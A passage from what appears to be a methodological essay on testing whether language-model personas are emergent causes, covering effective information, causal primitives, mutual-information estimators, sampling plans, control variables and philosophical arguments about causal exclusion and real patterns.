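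If the persona reading during the next reply stays the same but the model stops complying with harmful requests, the instruction affected compliance by a route that the persona variable doesn't capture. If the reading changes too, the instruction helped maintain the persona, and the map may still be adequate. The experimenter can run the same test by swapping the user's earlier messages or the topic. If an omitted variable changes behaviour while the persona value is fixed, the higher-level model has to include that variable, or the claim about the persona has to be limited to conversations in which the variable stays constant.

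## Estimating the measures from high-dimensional activations

The formulas for EI and CP require a finite set of states, but activations take practically continuous values. Even in a small model, the vector for one token at one layer may have 4,096 coordinates. To score the activation level, an experimenter has to divide each coordinate's range into bins or replace the sums with integrals. Both options involve choices that can determine whether the persona level scores higher.

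### Bounds and noise

Hoel's rule is to set every state equally often, but no distribution is uniform over all real numbers, so the experimenter has to choose limits. Liu, Yuan and Zhang (2024), in *An Exact Theory of Causal Emergence for Linear Stochastic Iteration Systems*, draw each coordinate from an interval of width L. Suppose there is one coordinate, whose next value is a times its current value plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Converted to bits, their formula is then

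EI = log₂(|a|L / (σ√(2πe)))

Doubling L adds 1 bit of EI per dimension, so a persona with a single coordinate gains 1 bit and the activations gain 4,096. Liu and colleagues therefore divide EI by the number of dimensions before they compare levels. L then cancels out of the comparison, as long as both levels use the same interval.

Once L is removed, the result depends on the units. Halving every position on the persona scale halves the noise, while a stays the same. With L fixed, the persona's EI rises by 1 bit, although nothing in the network has changed. Liu and colleagues know that shrinking the scale raises the score, and they cap the average uncertainty that a map may remove. But the experimenter chooses the cap, and it reappears as a separate term in their formula for the largest possible gain. A persona test can avoid the problem by setting each interval to the range of natural values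 along that coordinate, so that the interval shrinks with the scale.

Measuring information between continuous activations also requires noise. Chvykov and Hoel (2020), in *Causal Geometry*, point out that mutual information becomes infinite in a deterministic continuous system if one can set and measure values with perfect precision. This applies to every step from one layer to the next, because a forward pass is deterministic. Computers store activations with finite precision, which limits the information, but this limit is useless for comparing levels. At 16 bits per number, 4,096 numbers can carry at most 65,536 bits, and switching to 32 bits would double that limit even though the model would behave almost identically.

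### The divisor in CP

Binning the activations makes the number of possible states finite, but even two bins per coordinate give 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ states for 4,096 coordinates. CP is mutual information divided by the logarithm of the number of states, so the divisor is 4,096 bits for the activations and 1 bit for a two-valued persona.

The persona in the toy conversation scored 0.531. To match it, the activations would have to carry 0.531 × 4,096, or about 2,175 bits, from each step to the next. If the effect is new text, the reply would need at least 140 tokens to hold that much, because each token carries at most 15.6 bits. With this way of counting, almost any two-valued variable with a noticeable effect will score higher than the activations.

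### A linear Gaussian example

Suppose the activations have 4,096 independent directions. At each step, every direction keeps part of its current value and picks up Gaussian noise. If the experimenter also draws the starting values from a Gaussian distribution, each direction carries

I = ½ log₂(1 + S)

bits, where S is the signal-to-noise ratio: the variance that comes from the current value, divided by the variance of the noise. Let the persona direction have a ratio of 15, so that it carries 2 bits. The other 4,095 have a ratio of 0.1 and carry about 0.069 bits each.

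The lower level carries about 283.5 bits across all its directions, far more in total than the persona. Per dimension, however, it carries only 0.069 bits, and the persona carries about 29 times as much.

The persona wins because of its ratio, not because it represents a persona. If the direction for the topic of conversation also had a ratio of 15, it would win by the same factor, and with a ratio of 63 it would carry 3 bits, more than the persona. Liu and colleagues prove that the largest gain comes from keeping the directions in which the system best preserves differences. They also prove that the best map is not unique, because any invertible mixture of those directions does equally well. A persona coordinate blended with a topic coordinate could therefore be part of an optimal map. In one of their examples, four random walkers drift with correlated noise, and a weighted sum of their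 positions has a gain of 0.35 bits. The sum is mostly the fourth walker's position minus a larger multiple of the third's, which people would not ordinarily call a higher-level cause.

The number of bins also affects the results. With two equally likely bins per direction, the persona carries 0.60 bits and its CP is 0.60. With finer bins, its information rises towards 2 bits, but the divisor keeps growing, so CP can't exceed 0.5 with 16 bins or 0.25 with 256, which is less than half the two-bin score.

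The lower level is even more sensitive to how one counts its states. Suppose the experimenter saves 200 randomly drawn activation states and sets each equally often. The average next states that follow any two of them are almost 30 noise standard deviations apart, because thousands of small differences add up. One can therefore nearly always tell from the next state which of the 200 came before, so the lower level carries the full log₂ 200 = 7.64 bits and its CP is 1.

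| Measure | Activations | Persona |
|---|---|---|
| Total information, bits | 283.5 | 2 |
| Information per dimension, bits | 0.069 | 2 |
| CP, two bins per direction | 0.028 | 0.596 |
| CP, activations as a list of 200 saved states | 1.00 | 0.596 |

The network is the same in every row, so the change from a large loss for the persona to a large gain comes from earlier choices that seemed unimportant, such as the number of bins. A CP gain over binned activations is therefore very weak evidence of emergence.

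### Estimators of mutual information

The simplest approach is to assume that everything is linear and Gaussian, fit the gains and the noise, and calculate the information from a formula. This needs far less data than a method without assumptions, though the matrix of gains for 4,096 dimensions still has 16.8 million entries. The Gaussian assumption is also risky for personas. If a conversation tends to settle into one of two characters, the distribution of the persona coordinate will have two peaks, which a single Gaussian can't describe.

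Some Gaussian formulas are also accurate only when signals are strong. The one that Liu and colleagues use ignores the noise's contribution to the spread of the next value. In the example above, it gives −1.9 bits for each weak direction and about −7,800 bits in total, although mutual information can't be negative. It also overestimates the persona's gain per dimension, giving 3.6 bits instead of the correct 1.9.

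Nearest-neighbour estimators infer how concentrated the data are from the distances between each point and its closest neighbours, without assuming that the data's distribution has a particular shape. They work well for a few coordinates, such as the persona's position now and one reply later. However, *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) reports that earlier work showed the classical version needs exponentially many samples when the mutual information is large.

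Neural estimators train a network to tell real pairs of cause and effect from shuffled ones. One of these, MINE, gives the network's score f a high value for real pairs and a low value for shuffled pairs, then calculates

average of f over real pairs − ln(average of eᶠ over shuffled pairs)

The average of the exponential is hard to estimate, because a few very rare shuffled pairs can dominate it and a sample will usually miss them. McAllester and Stratos show that N samples therefore cannot guarantee a lower bound on mutual information greater than ln N nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). They also found an error in the original proof that MINE needs only a moderate number of samples.

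Their main theorem applies to any method that takes N samples and returns a lower bound on mutual information that is correct at least 99% of the time, whatever the distribution. With probability at least 0.96, that bound is no higher than 2 ln N + 5 nats. With a million samples, such a method can therefore certify at most about 47 bits. Certifying the 283.5 bits in the Gaussian example would take about 4 × 10⁴¹ samples.

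The proof uses the same reasoning as the birthday problem. If someone draws N items from a population much larger than N², there will usually be no repeats, and the sample will look the same however much larger the population is. A sample without repeats therefore can't show that the entropy is higher than about 2 ln N. The same limit applies to mutual information, because it can't exceed entropy. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) concludes that the sample size has to grow exponentially with the amount of mutual information one wants to certify.

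The theorem rules out guarantees that hold for all distributions, but an estimate can still be accurate without such a guarantee. McAllester and Stratos suggest training one model to predict the effect on its own and another to predict it from the cause, then subtracting the second model's average error in bits from the first's. They compared this with other estimators on pairs of 128-dimensional Gaussian vectors. When the true information was 153 bits, MINE gave 50, a contrastive method gave 7, and theirs gave 150. But they tuned every estimator's settings to get as close as possible to the known answer, which can't be done with activations because the true value is unknown.

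On real text, the method gave 120 bits for pairs of related news articles and −2.4 bits after the pairs were shuffled. The true value for shuffled pairs is zero, so shuffling is an easy way to measure an estimator's error. But a good result on shuffled data doesn't show that the estimator is accurate when the information is high.

### Methods designed for causal emergence

*Dynamical Reversibility and A New Theory of Causal Emergence based on SVD* measures emergence more directly, replacing the search for a good grouping with a calculation on the transition table. Each singular value of the table measures how strongly one pattern of differences between states carries over to the next step. If every state has one certain successor that no other state shares, the singular values all equal 1. The method raises each singular value to a chosen power, then compares the average of the large ones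 with the average of all of them.

For the toy conversation with two personas and eight states, the singular values are 1, 0.8 and six zeros. With a power of 1, the average of the two non-zero values is 0.9 and the average of all eight is 0.225, so the gain is 0.675. The method correctly suggests two groups without trying any partitions. The CP gain for the same grouping was 0.354, but the two numbers aren't interchangeable. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* cautions that EI and reversibility measure different things, even though they correspond within a common framework.

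*SVD-based Causal Emergence for Gaussian Iterative Systems* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to continuous states by combining the noise in the forward dynamics with the noise in the reversed dynamics. It produces a coarse-graining as well as a score. It still requires a good model of the dynamics, and the directions it finds could represent topic or language rather than persona. It would be most useful for finding alternative variables that the persona must outperform.

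Chvykov and Hoel deal with infinite precision by adding an error in setting the cause and another in measuring the effect. In their example of a dimmer switch, if both errors are 3% of the range and brightness rises evenly with the setting, their formula gives about 2.5 bits, compared with 1 bit for an on-off switch. The dimmer's advantage shrinks as the errors grow, and by the same formula it disappears when both reach about 9%, although the formula is only approximate for errors that large. At that point the middle settings are hard to tell apart, so using them as often as the ends wastes interventions. As in the dispute over uniform interventions, the on-off switch scores higher at larger errors only because the experimenter has stopped using the middle settings, which someone with a dimmer could also do.

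The two errors would still be worth measuring for personas. The first is how far the persona coordinate lands from its target when an experimenter sets it with a prompt or a vector, and the second is how much the behavioural score varies for reasons other than the persona. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* explains that the theory also connects EI to Fisher information, which measures how sharply the distribution of effects responds to a small change in the cause. An experimenter could calculate this from the network's next-token probabilities, but it would describe only small changes around one state.

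A neural network can also learn the coarse-graining. In *Neural Information Squeezer for Causal Emergence*, Zhang and Liu (2022) transform the detailed state with an invertible network, then keep only q of the resulting numbers. A second network predicts those q numbers one step ahead. To turn the prediction back into a detailed state, they fill the missing places with random noise and run the first network in reverse. They train the system to predict the detailed state accurately, then choose the q with the greatest gain in EI per dimension.

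The method was tested on two systems with known answers. In the first, two noisy sensors each measured the position and velocity of a spring, with opposite errors. The method recovered the true position and velocity, and the gain was largest at q = 2. In the second, seven states led at random to one another and an eighth always led to itself. The method grouped the seven together and kept the eighth separate.

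A persona would be a poor candidate for this method, because it isn't supposed to predict the detailed activations, which also depend on topic and wording. Dividing by q also favours small descriptions. Zhang and Liu prove that the mutual information from one step to the next is about the same at every q for which the model is well trained, so fewer dimensions mean more information per dimension.

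*Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems* (Sas, Rosas and colleagues, 2026) improves a test related to synergy, the information that parts carry only in combination. The older test takes the information a higher-level variable carries about its own future and subtracts the information each part carries about that future. If the parts share information, the test subtracts it once for every part. Suppose a persona carries 0.5 bits about its next value, and each of 4,096 units carries the same 0.01 bits. The old score is 0.5 − 40.96, or about −40.5 bits. Adding back the 4,095 extra copies raises it to 0.49 bits.

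The correction raised the average score from −0.01 to 0.98 in six recordings of ten schooling fish, and from −1.39 to 0.66 in a simulated flock of ten birds that flew in a rigid formation.

A language model is a much harder case than ten similar animals. Sas and colleagues define shared information as the smallest amount that any single part carries. If one of the 4,096 units carries no information about the persona, the first correction is zero and the score stays near −40. Higher-order corrections use smaller groups of units, but the second requires about 4,000 extra terms and the third over 8 million.

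### Measurements in neural networks

Researchers have measured EI only in very small neural networks. In their 2020 noise-injection study, Mattsson and colleagues trained two networks three times each. One classified iris flowers and had layers of 4, 5, 5 and 3 units. The other recognised the digits 0 to 4 in images shrunk to 5 by 5 pixels and had layers of 25, 6, 6 and 5 units. EI changed most while the networks were learning fastest, and was mostly flat once they had begun to overfit.

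They also showed how EI depends on the weight of a single connection. With one common type of unit, EI peaked at a weight of about 2.72 and fell at higher weights, because a very strong connection pushes the receiving unit to its limit whatever the sending unit does. The number of bins changed the height of this curve but not its general shape.

Sampling tests by Mattsson and colleagues show why the method doesn't scale. With eight bins per unit, a layer of six units has 262,144 joint states, and the EI estimates for layers up to this width settled only after about ten million samples. Before that, the estimate rose and then fell as samples were added, so a small study could overestimate or underestimate EI. Mattsson and colleagues also proposed an easier measure that adds up the information between pairs of units, but it misses effects that need several units at once. They tracked whole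 layers during training and never compared a layer with a coarser description of itself, so their results have no bearing on personas.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Semantic Emergence in Language Models*, define "information emergence" as the difference between two measures of mutual information between successive layers. The first is for the vector at the last token of a sequence, which can draw on all the earlier tokens. The second is the average for single tokens that the model processes alone. They applied a MINE-style estimator to four models with up to 3 billion parameters, using about 300,000 or more sequences per dataset, most of them 8 to 10 tokens long.

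In ordinary sentences, the score rose from token to token and levelled off at around the sixth. In lists such as "France, Mexico, Egypt, Russia," it rose only when a new item appeared. For GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model, the score rose from 4.0 with one item to 82.5 with six, then fell to 71.5 with seven. The study also ran text written by people and by larger models through GPT-2 XL. By the ninth token, the score was about 19 for human text and 39 for GPT-4 text.

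The highest scores can't be correct. A model computes its activations from the text without randomness, so two layers can't share more information than the text contains. The country lists drew on 25 countries, so a list of six contains at most 6 × log₂ 25 = 27.9 bits, even if countries could repeat. The animal and colour lists had fewer items to choose from. A score of 82.5 bits is about three times the maximum. The estimator probably overfitted, because Chen and colleagues trained and evaluated it on the same sequences and kept the highest value it reached during training. The scores for ordinary sentences may be in the right range, but 39 bits is well above the 18 bits that this kind of estimator can guarantee with 300,000 samples.

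Even with better estimates, this would not be a test of persona. The "macro" variable is a full activation vector with as many coordinates as the "micro" one, so there is no coarse-graining. The two levels also describe different inputs, a sequence and isolated tokens, when they should describe the same state in more or less detail. Nobody assigned the model a character or intervened on anything. The score mostly measures how much more varied a sequence is than a single token.

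### A sampling plan

A persona test can measure how much of the activations' information about a specific effect the persona captures, without estimating the total information in the activations. If the effect has only two values, such as which of two personas speaks next or whether the model complies with a request, neither the activations nor the persona can carry more than 1 bit about it. This is far below the maximum amount of information that can be certified from samples.

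A reasonable design uses 200 saved conversations, 100 for each persona, with the same mix of topics. The experimenter restores each one, sends a fixed user message and samples 50 replies with different random seeds, for 10,000 replies in total. Let C be the saved conversation, M its persona and N the effect. The persona carries H(N) − H(N|M) of information about the effect, the exact state C carries H(N) − H(N|C), and their difference is the closure gap. The experimenter doesn't need to model the 4,096-dimensional distribution, because the effect's uncertainty after each state can be estimated directly from the 50 replies.

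Too few replies per state would create a false gap, because small samples make outcomes look more predictable than they are. If the true chance of a switch is 0.1, a state will often show no switches in ten replies, and its outcome will appear certain. In the toy conversation with two personas of four states each, the true gap is zero, but ten replies per state would give an average gap of 0.084 bits, more than the real gap of 0.072 bits for the wavering assistant. With 50 replies per state, the false gap falls to 0.015 bits.

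When the effect has two values, a standard correction adds 1/(2R ln 2) bits to each entropy estimated from R replies. The remaining error is about 0.012 bits with ten replies and less than 0.001 bits with 50. When the options are single tokens, reading their exact probabilities avoids this error.

The error bars have to reflect the number of conversations, since 50 replies from one conversation are not 50 independent tests of the persona. Suppose there are 200 conversations with 50 replies each, and half the conversations switch persona with probability 0 and half with probability 0.2. Treating all 10,000 replies as independent gives a standard error of about 0.010 bits for the persona's information, when it should be about 0.024. Sampling 500 replies per conversation would barely reduce the correct standard error, while using 800 conversations would halve it. The experimenter can estimate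 the error by repeatedly drawing 200 conversations with replacement and recalculating everything. Conversations that started from the same prompt should stay together in each draw.

The same replies can also provide controls. Shuffling the persona labels among the conversations should bring the persona's information close to zero. The experimenter should also score binary variables based on random directions, on the strongest directions in the activations, and on features such as topic or formality. The experimenter should report any CP score for several numbers of bins, and with the lower level counted both as binned coordinates and as a list of saved states.

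### Checks on systems with known answers

Before using this procedure on a language model, the experimenter should run it on simulated systems. To imitate activations, they can assign each state of a toy chain a random point in a 4,096-dimensional space and add noise. They then try to find the persona from the vectors alone, using the same kind of map as in the real test.

| Simulated system | Correct answer | Problem that a wrong answer would suggest |
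|---|---|---|
| Two personas with four states each | Persona carries 0.531 bits, closure gap is 0 | Too few replies per state, or a poor map |
| Steady and wavering assistant | Closure gap is 0.072 bits | Too little data to detect a hidden difference |
| Gaussian system with 4,096 directions | 283.5 bits in total, 2 for the persona | An estimator that fails when information is high |
| Any of these with shuffled labels | Persona carries about 0 bits | Overfitting, or test data used to build the map |

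For a more realistic check, the experimenter could train a small transformer on text from a chain with known switching probabilities. The transformer may not learn the chain perfectly, so the experimenter could compare the estimates with the switching rates in a very large sample of the transformer's own output.

One correct result could be luck, so each simulation should run at least 100 times with new random numbers. About 95 of every 100 95%-level intervals should contain the true value. If only 70 do, the intervals are too narrow, and those from the real model probably are too.

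## Which results would count

The experimenter has to write down the rule for interpreting the scores before measuring the real model. Even a well-tested procedure produces many scores, and an experimenter who sees them before choosing a rule can probably find some number of bins or some distribution for which the persona scores highest.

### A decision rule

A persona has to pass three steps in order.

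1. Validity. Different ways of setting the same persona should have nearly the same effects in new conversations. A reasonable tolerance is a difference of 0.1 in the probability of any behaviour the experimenter has chosen to measure.
2. Gain. With matched distributions, the persona's CP should exceed that of the activations by a minimum chosen in advance. This should hold for both versions of CP and for every planned way of counting the activation states.
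3. Rivals. The persona's gain should exceed that of every valid control variable of the same size.

Another laboratory could defend different thresholds. With any threshold, the persona passes a step only if the whole 95% interval lies on the passing side, and fails only if the whole interval lies on the failing side. If the interval includes the threshold, the experimenter should report the step as undecided.

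Validity comes first because a bad grouping can still score highly. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* points out that the original theory chose the grouping with the highest EI and did not penalise a loss of closure. The merged steady and wavering assistant fails the validity step because its two realisers differ by 0.2 in the chance of a switch, so its gain in CP doesn't count.

When the distributions are matched, a higher level can't carry more bits than the level below it, so the gain step doesn't require more bits. If it did, every persona would fail before the experiment began. The step requires both versions of CP because, with matched distributions, the version based on determinism and specificity can rise only if its divisor shrinks.

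### Control variables

A control of the same size has the same number of values as the persona, and they occur in the same proportions. Each type of control should also get the same number of attempts, so an experimenter who kept the best of 20 persona vectors should keep the best of 20 controls of each type.

Any serious variable should score higher than random groupings, which are made by shuffling the persona labels among the saved conversations. Random directions are somewhat harder to beat, because they can pick up real differences between conversations. If the persona were no better than a random direction, it would have a 1 in 100 chance of scoring higher than all of 99 random directions. The highest-variance direction is harder still to beat, because it captures whatever differs most between conversations. The experimenter should also test ordinary variables, such as the topic, the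 language of the reply and whether the reply is a list or prose.

A model that always answers in French once asked to is a hard case. The language of its replies is stable and easy to set, and the language of earlier replies predicts that of later ones very well, but nobody would call this a discovery about the causal role of characters.

Suppose a conversation has eight states, one for each combination of two personas, two languages and two styles of wording. At each step the persona stays the same with probability 0.9, the language never changes and the wording is random. The experimenter sets all eight states equally often. There are 35 ways to divide the states into two groups of four.

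| Variable | Information about its next value, bits | CP (determinism and specificity) | CP (sufficiency and necessity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight exact states | 1.531 | 0.510 | 0.326 |
| Persona | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0.640 |
| Language | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Assistant in French or other persona in English, against the rest | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0.640 |
| Best of the 32 other equal divisions | 0.151 | 0.151 | 0.203 |

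The persona is valid and gains on both scores. It beats 32 of the other 34 divisions by a wide margin, so a study that used only random groupings as controls would probably report a success. But language gains far more. The persona also ties with an artificial variable that groups the French-speaking assistant with the English-speaking version of the other persona, because the language never changes and so this variable switches exactly when the persona does.

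We can separate these variables by looking at other effects. Suppose the assistant complies with a harmful request with probability 0.02 and the other persona with probability 0.62, whichever language they use. The persona then carries 0.355 bits about compliance, while the language and the artificial variable carry none.

A persona should influence many unrelated behaviours, whereas answering in French has one very reliable effect. The experimenter should therefore choose several behaviours in advance, such as compliance, how the model shares money and whether it calls itself an AI. If the language of the replies scored as well as the persona across all of them, the result would not be specific to personas.

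### Published attempts

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a run of the whole test. The closest study is by Ustaomeroglu and Qu, who checked whether their compressed states were approximately closed. They trained small networks to predict each representation one token ahead and measured R², the share of variation the prediction explains. In four combinations of model and dataset, the compressed states scored between 0.908 and 0.979. The best alternative in each combination scored between 0.574 and 0.786. The alternatives included an equally large set of principal components.

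Part of this lead may come from overlap, because each compressed state summarises all the text so far and two neighbouring states therefore cover almost the same text. The alternatives use the activations at a single token. Even a running average of pure noise over the last 20 tokens would predict its own next value with an R² of 0.90. A fairer comparison would average the alternatives over earlier tokens too.

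The steering results are harder to dismiss. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu steered a model towards states associated with resolving ambiguity, the expected behaviour appeared on 30 of 33 new prompts, compared with 20 of 33 for steering with sparse features. The study therefore covers parts of the validity and rival steps. However, its states represent phases of reasoning, such as checking an answer, and the researchers measured self-prediction and control instead of a causal gain over the activations. They also found that states trained without labels predicted sycophancy less well than states trained with them, so a variable that predicts itself well may not tell us much about a particular behaviour.

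In *On Causal Emergence*, Filae (2026), apparently an AI agent writing about its own journal, informally applied the newer theory to 6,810 entries, using only their text. CP was between 0.14 and 0.17 for transitions between 574 topics, but fell towards zero when Filae grouped the topics into "reflective", "operational" and other. Filae concluded that no higher-level self emerges from the topics.

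Small samples could produce the same pattern. Suppose every topic were equally likely to follow every other, and the journal contained 200 successors for each. The true CP would be zero, but the measured CP for 574 topics would be about 0.20, because 200 successors can't cover 574 topics evenly. Grouping the topics would bring the measured CP close to zero. Filae doesn't mention a correction for this or a shuffled control. The analysis also involved no interventions and measured categories of topics rather than personas.

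Riedl and Rosas (2026) argue in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that any claim of emergence needs a falsifiable criterion, and they propose synergy. They describe a study of attention heads, the parts of a layer that retrieve information from earlier tokens. Synergy was highest in the middle layers, and untrained networks lacked this pattern. Removing synergistic heads harmed performance on complex tasks more than removing redundant ones. A persona study could use the same combination of a measure, a control and an intervention, but the attention-head study looked at pairs of heads and didn't compare activations with a persona.

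### What each result would warrant

If a persona fails the validity step, it is not a well-defined cause in the conversations tested, but a similar variable might be. In the toy example, splitting the assistant into a steady assistant and a wavering one solves the problem completely. The experimenter should test any such change on new conversations, because enough splitting will make any variable fit the old ones. If every new batch of conversations requires another split, the persona is probably the wrong level of description.

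A persona can also be valid without carrying emergent causal information in Hoel's sense, like the two blocks in his eight-state chain once every state leads only to itself. Such a persona would still be useful for predicting and monitoring a model. It would also meet the minimum that Krakauer and colleagues set for any claim of emergence, which is a coarse-graining that shortens the description and remains predictive.

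A persona that gains only with uniform interventions is efficient to test, and one that gains only because of the divisor uses its few possible values well. Neither result shows that personas carry more causal information than activations.

If the persona gains on both versions of CP, but topic and language gain at least as much, that would be evidence that the model has higher-level causes and that the persona is one of them. It would not be a reason to single out character as the level at which to explain the model's behaviour.

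The best possible result is a persona that gains more than all the controls under every reported choice of map, bins, matched distribution and effect. Character would then be among the best places to look for the causes of that model's replies, at least in conversations like those tested. This still wouldn't show that character is the best place, because there are about 8 × 10⁵⁹ ways to divide 200 saved conversations into two groups, too many to test them all. A harder test would compare the persona with a variable found by a search algorithm that has no information about personas. The algorithm would search half the conversations, and the other half would be used to score the variable it found. It would be remarkable if a persona gained as much as that variable.

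### Reading a negative result

A persona may seem to have no effect because the experimenter changed the wrong part of the network. In *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression in Decoder-Only Language Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B play a terse emergency nurse. They then replaced parts of its cache with activations from the same model playing Priya, an anxious coding bootcamp graduate, and asked it why a sourdough starter had died. Replacing layers 1 to 8 made the stored values in those layers closely match Priya's, but the replies contained essentially none of her typical phrases. Replacing layers 9 to 20 produced a similarly close match, and the replies contained about 15 such phrases per 100 words.

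Someone who had edited only the early layers might have concluded that Priya's persona doesn't affect the replies. The close match at those layers is no evidence that the intervention worked, because the researchers had just put the values there. (The study used one pair of characters, one question and ten short replies per condition, so the best layers may differ elsewhere.)

Sun and colleagues also pushed the activations towards Priya at a single late layer, and found that the shift had almost entirely disappeared at the next token. They interpret this as the model restoring its own state, but the result doesn't show that the model resists a change of persona. An edit at layer 28 can reach layer 28 of the next token only through the newly chosen word, so most of the shift would disappear even if the model didn't resist.

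The language of the replies can serve as a positive control. An instruction to answer in French clearly changes what the model writes, so if the procedure finds no effect of language, something is wrong with the procedure. If it finds an effect of language but none of persona, the experimenter should check three other explanations:

- The map is probably poor if vectors extracted in different ways label the same replies differently, or if readers can easily tell apart two characters that the variable treats as one.
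- The intervention is probably too weak if the persona reading barely moves, or if long conversations change the model's behaviour but steering doesn't.
- The estimate is too noisy if its interval includes effects large enough to matter. For example, an interval from 0 to 0.08 bits rules out an effect of 0.1 bits but not one of 0.05.

A negative result counts against the persona level if none of these explanations fits. That requires several maps to agree on the persona, natural conversations to change it as intended, and the uncertainty interval to be narrow. The result is negative if changing the persona still leaves the chosen behaviours almost unchanged, or if the exact state predicts them much better than the persona does.

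Even then, the result might apply only to personas that a simple variable can capture. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) argues that failing to find a compact mechanism would not prove that a model has no projectible character, meaning one whose past behaviour supports predictions about new cases. The character could depend on many scattered parts of the network. To draw a conclusion about character in general, an experimenter should therefore also test a variable based on text, such as a judge's rating of the model's earlier replies. The paper also warns against the opposite error, mistaking a direction that controls a few stylistic habits for the whole character.

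### The causal criterion and the exclusion argument

Suppose a persona passes all three steps. The argument that it is therefore real has two premises:

1. Anything that makes a causal difference of its own is real.
2. A persona that passes the test makes such a difference.

The causal criterion of existence often takes a different form, that a thing is real only if it makes a causal difference. That version could rule out a persona that failed the test, but it couldn't establish that a successful one exists. It is also more controversial, since many philosophers think numbers exist even though they cause nothing. The version in the first premise is easier to accept, so the argument depends mainly on whether the persona makes a difference *of its own*. The exclusion argument denies this:

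1. The activations, together with the random numbers used in sampling, are sufficient to produce every reply.
2. The persona is not identical to the activations that realise it, because other activations could have realised the same persona.
3. A reply doesn't have two separate sufficient causes, except in unusual cases such as a death from two bullets that strike at the same moment.
4. A persona and its activations are not like the two bullets.
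5. So the persona doesn't cause the reply.

For a language model, it is hard to deny that the activations and random numbers are sufficient for the output, or that a persona is distinct from the activations that realise it. The weakest premise is the one that forbids two sufficient causes. Two bullets that each suffice to kill a person are separate causes because someone could have fired either without the other, but nobody can set a persona without setting activations. It is therefore unclear why one should rule out the other as a cause.

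The argument may also rule out too much. If lower-level causes always exclude higher-level ones, activations don't cause replies either, because activations are a coarse description of voltages in a computer chip. Hoel describes the general worry as causal powers draining away to the lowest level of physics.

Hoel has changed his answer. In the 2013 theory, a higher level with more EI had more causal power, so it could exclude the lower one. He now considers this counterintuitive, and in his newer theory each level contributes and none overrides the others. In the toy conversation with two personas and eight states, the exact states contribute 0.177 of the total CP of 0.531 and the persona 0.354. Hoel argues that the persona's contribution can't be reduced to the lower level, even though the persona itself can.

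This is a coherent way to divide up a score, but it doesn't refute the exclusion argument. A reductionist can accept both numbers and deny that CP measures an amount of causal power. The model would write the same replies whichever level is credited with causing them.

### Emergence in the description

Dewhurst (2020), in *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, argues that EI supports only an epistemic kind of emergence, in which a higher-level description can be better for predicting and explaining a system without adding new causal power to it. EI relies on an interventionist account of causation, on which a cause is something one can change in order to change something else. Dewhurst thinks this account is good at identifying causal explanations but was not designed to discover causal powers.

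Dewhurst objects to the claim that interventions reveal causal powers, because every intervention on a higher level is also an intervention on the level below. Philosophers call such interventions fat-handed because they change more than one thing at once. If the outcome changes, the experiment can't show that the higher level was responsible. Someone who could track every detail could in principle have made the same predictions and interventions at the lower level.

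Personas fit this objection well. The activations fix the persona, so no experiment can change the persona while holding all the activations constant.

An experimenter can change the activations while keeping the persona the same. If the model's behaviour stays the same across many such changes, the details that changed did not matter for that behaviour. This would be a fact about the network, true even for someone who knew every activation. Calling the emergence "epistemic" is fair if it means the persona has no causal powers beyond those of the activations, but misleading if it suggests that the result is only about human ignorance.

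Dewhurst also leaves room for a stronger conclusion. If causation consists only of informational relationships of this kind, emergence in the description may be the only kind possible. It would then be a weak form of ontological emergence, meaning emergence in what exists. Dewhurst doesn't take a side on whether this view of causation is right.

Dewhurst uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of real patterns to explain how emergence can be both causal and epistemic. Real patterns are regularities that a higher-level description tracks better than a lower-level one. James Ladyman and Don Ross give two conditions for a pattern to be real. First, it must be projectible from at least one physically possible perspective, meaning that someone with that perspective could use it to predict new cases. Second, it must encode information about something more efficiently than a complete list of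 details does, and some aspect of that thing must be impossible to track from that perspective without the pattern.

A persona could plausibly meet these conditions. For a conversation of 1,000 tokens, the residual stream in the earlier example contains 320 million numbers, or about 5 billion bits at 16 bits per number. A persona label takes only a few bits, and tests on new conversations would show whether it is projectible. It is harder to assess whether nothing else could do the tracking, because someone with unlimited computing power could do it from the activations. But for a user who sees only the text, noticing the change of character may be the only practical way to predict that a model will keep encouraging a delusion.

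On this reading, a valid persona that adds nothing to CP can still be real, because it can be a compact and projectible summary. This standard is fairly easy to meet, since the language of a reply is also a real pattern.

### Minds and personas

Evidence that a persona is a real pattern isn't enough to support views that identify minds with personas. In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) ask whether characters have beliefs, desires and psychological continuity. Illusionists answer that characters are projections in the mind of the user. A positive result would be evidence against the idea that a character exists only in the user's mind, because the persona would affect replies that nobody read. But an illusionist could accept this and still deny that the persona has mental states, because something can affect replies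 without having mental states, as the language they are written in does.

Beckmann and Butlin say that persona views would gain support if researchers found states in the network that work like beliefs or preferences and depend on the active persona. They cite a direction in activation space that tracks how much a model prefers a task. Activation along this direction is high for creative writing and low for writing a phishing email when the assistant persona is active, but high for phishing when an evil persona is active. Persona views would lose support if such states turned out to be rare or if personas had little influence on them, even if personas had passed every step of the causal test.

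Another objection is that a persona is more like a personality than a mind. Beckmann and Butlin discuss Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose character changed radically after an iron rod passed through his brain. Most people think Gage survived as the same person. A model whose persona changes might likewise be one mind with a new personality, especially since the new persona can still draw on everything in the cache. A causal gain can't settle whether a persona is a mind or a personality, because personalities have effects too.

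Validity matters more than gain for the view that a persona is a single mind across many conversations. This view requires that people can recognise the same persona in different conversations, so realisers from those conversations should have similar effects. If they don't, the view faces a serious problem, however high the persona's CP. That result would be less of a problem for Beckmann and Butlin's other proposal, that each stretch of a conversation with one persona is a separate mind. This proposal needs a principled way to tell when one persona replaces another, but it doesn't need the same persona to recur in other conversations.

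Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them predicts its behaviour well enough. For them, a valid persona that predicts behaviour well could be enough, even without a causal gain over the activations. But they would still have to decide what has the beliefs. Anthropic compares a language model to an actor or author who can portray many characters. If that comparison is right, a persona could beat every control in the test and still be a character, and any mind would belong to the model portraying it.
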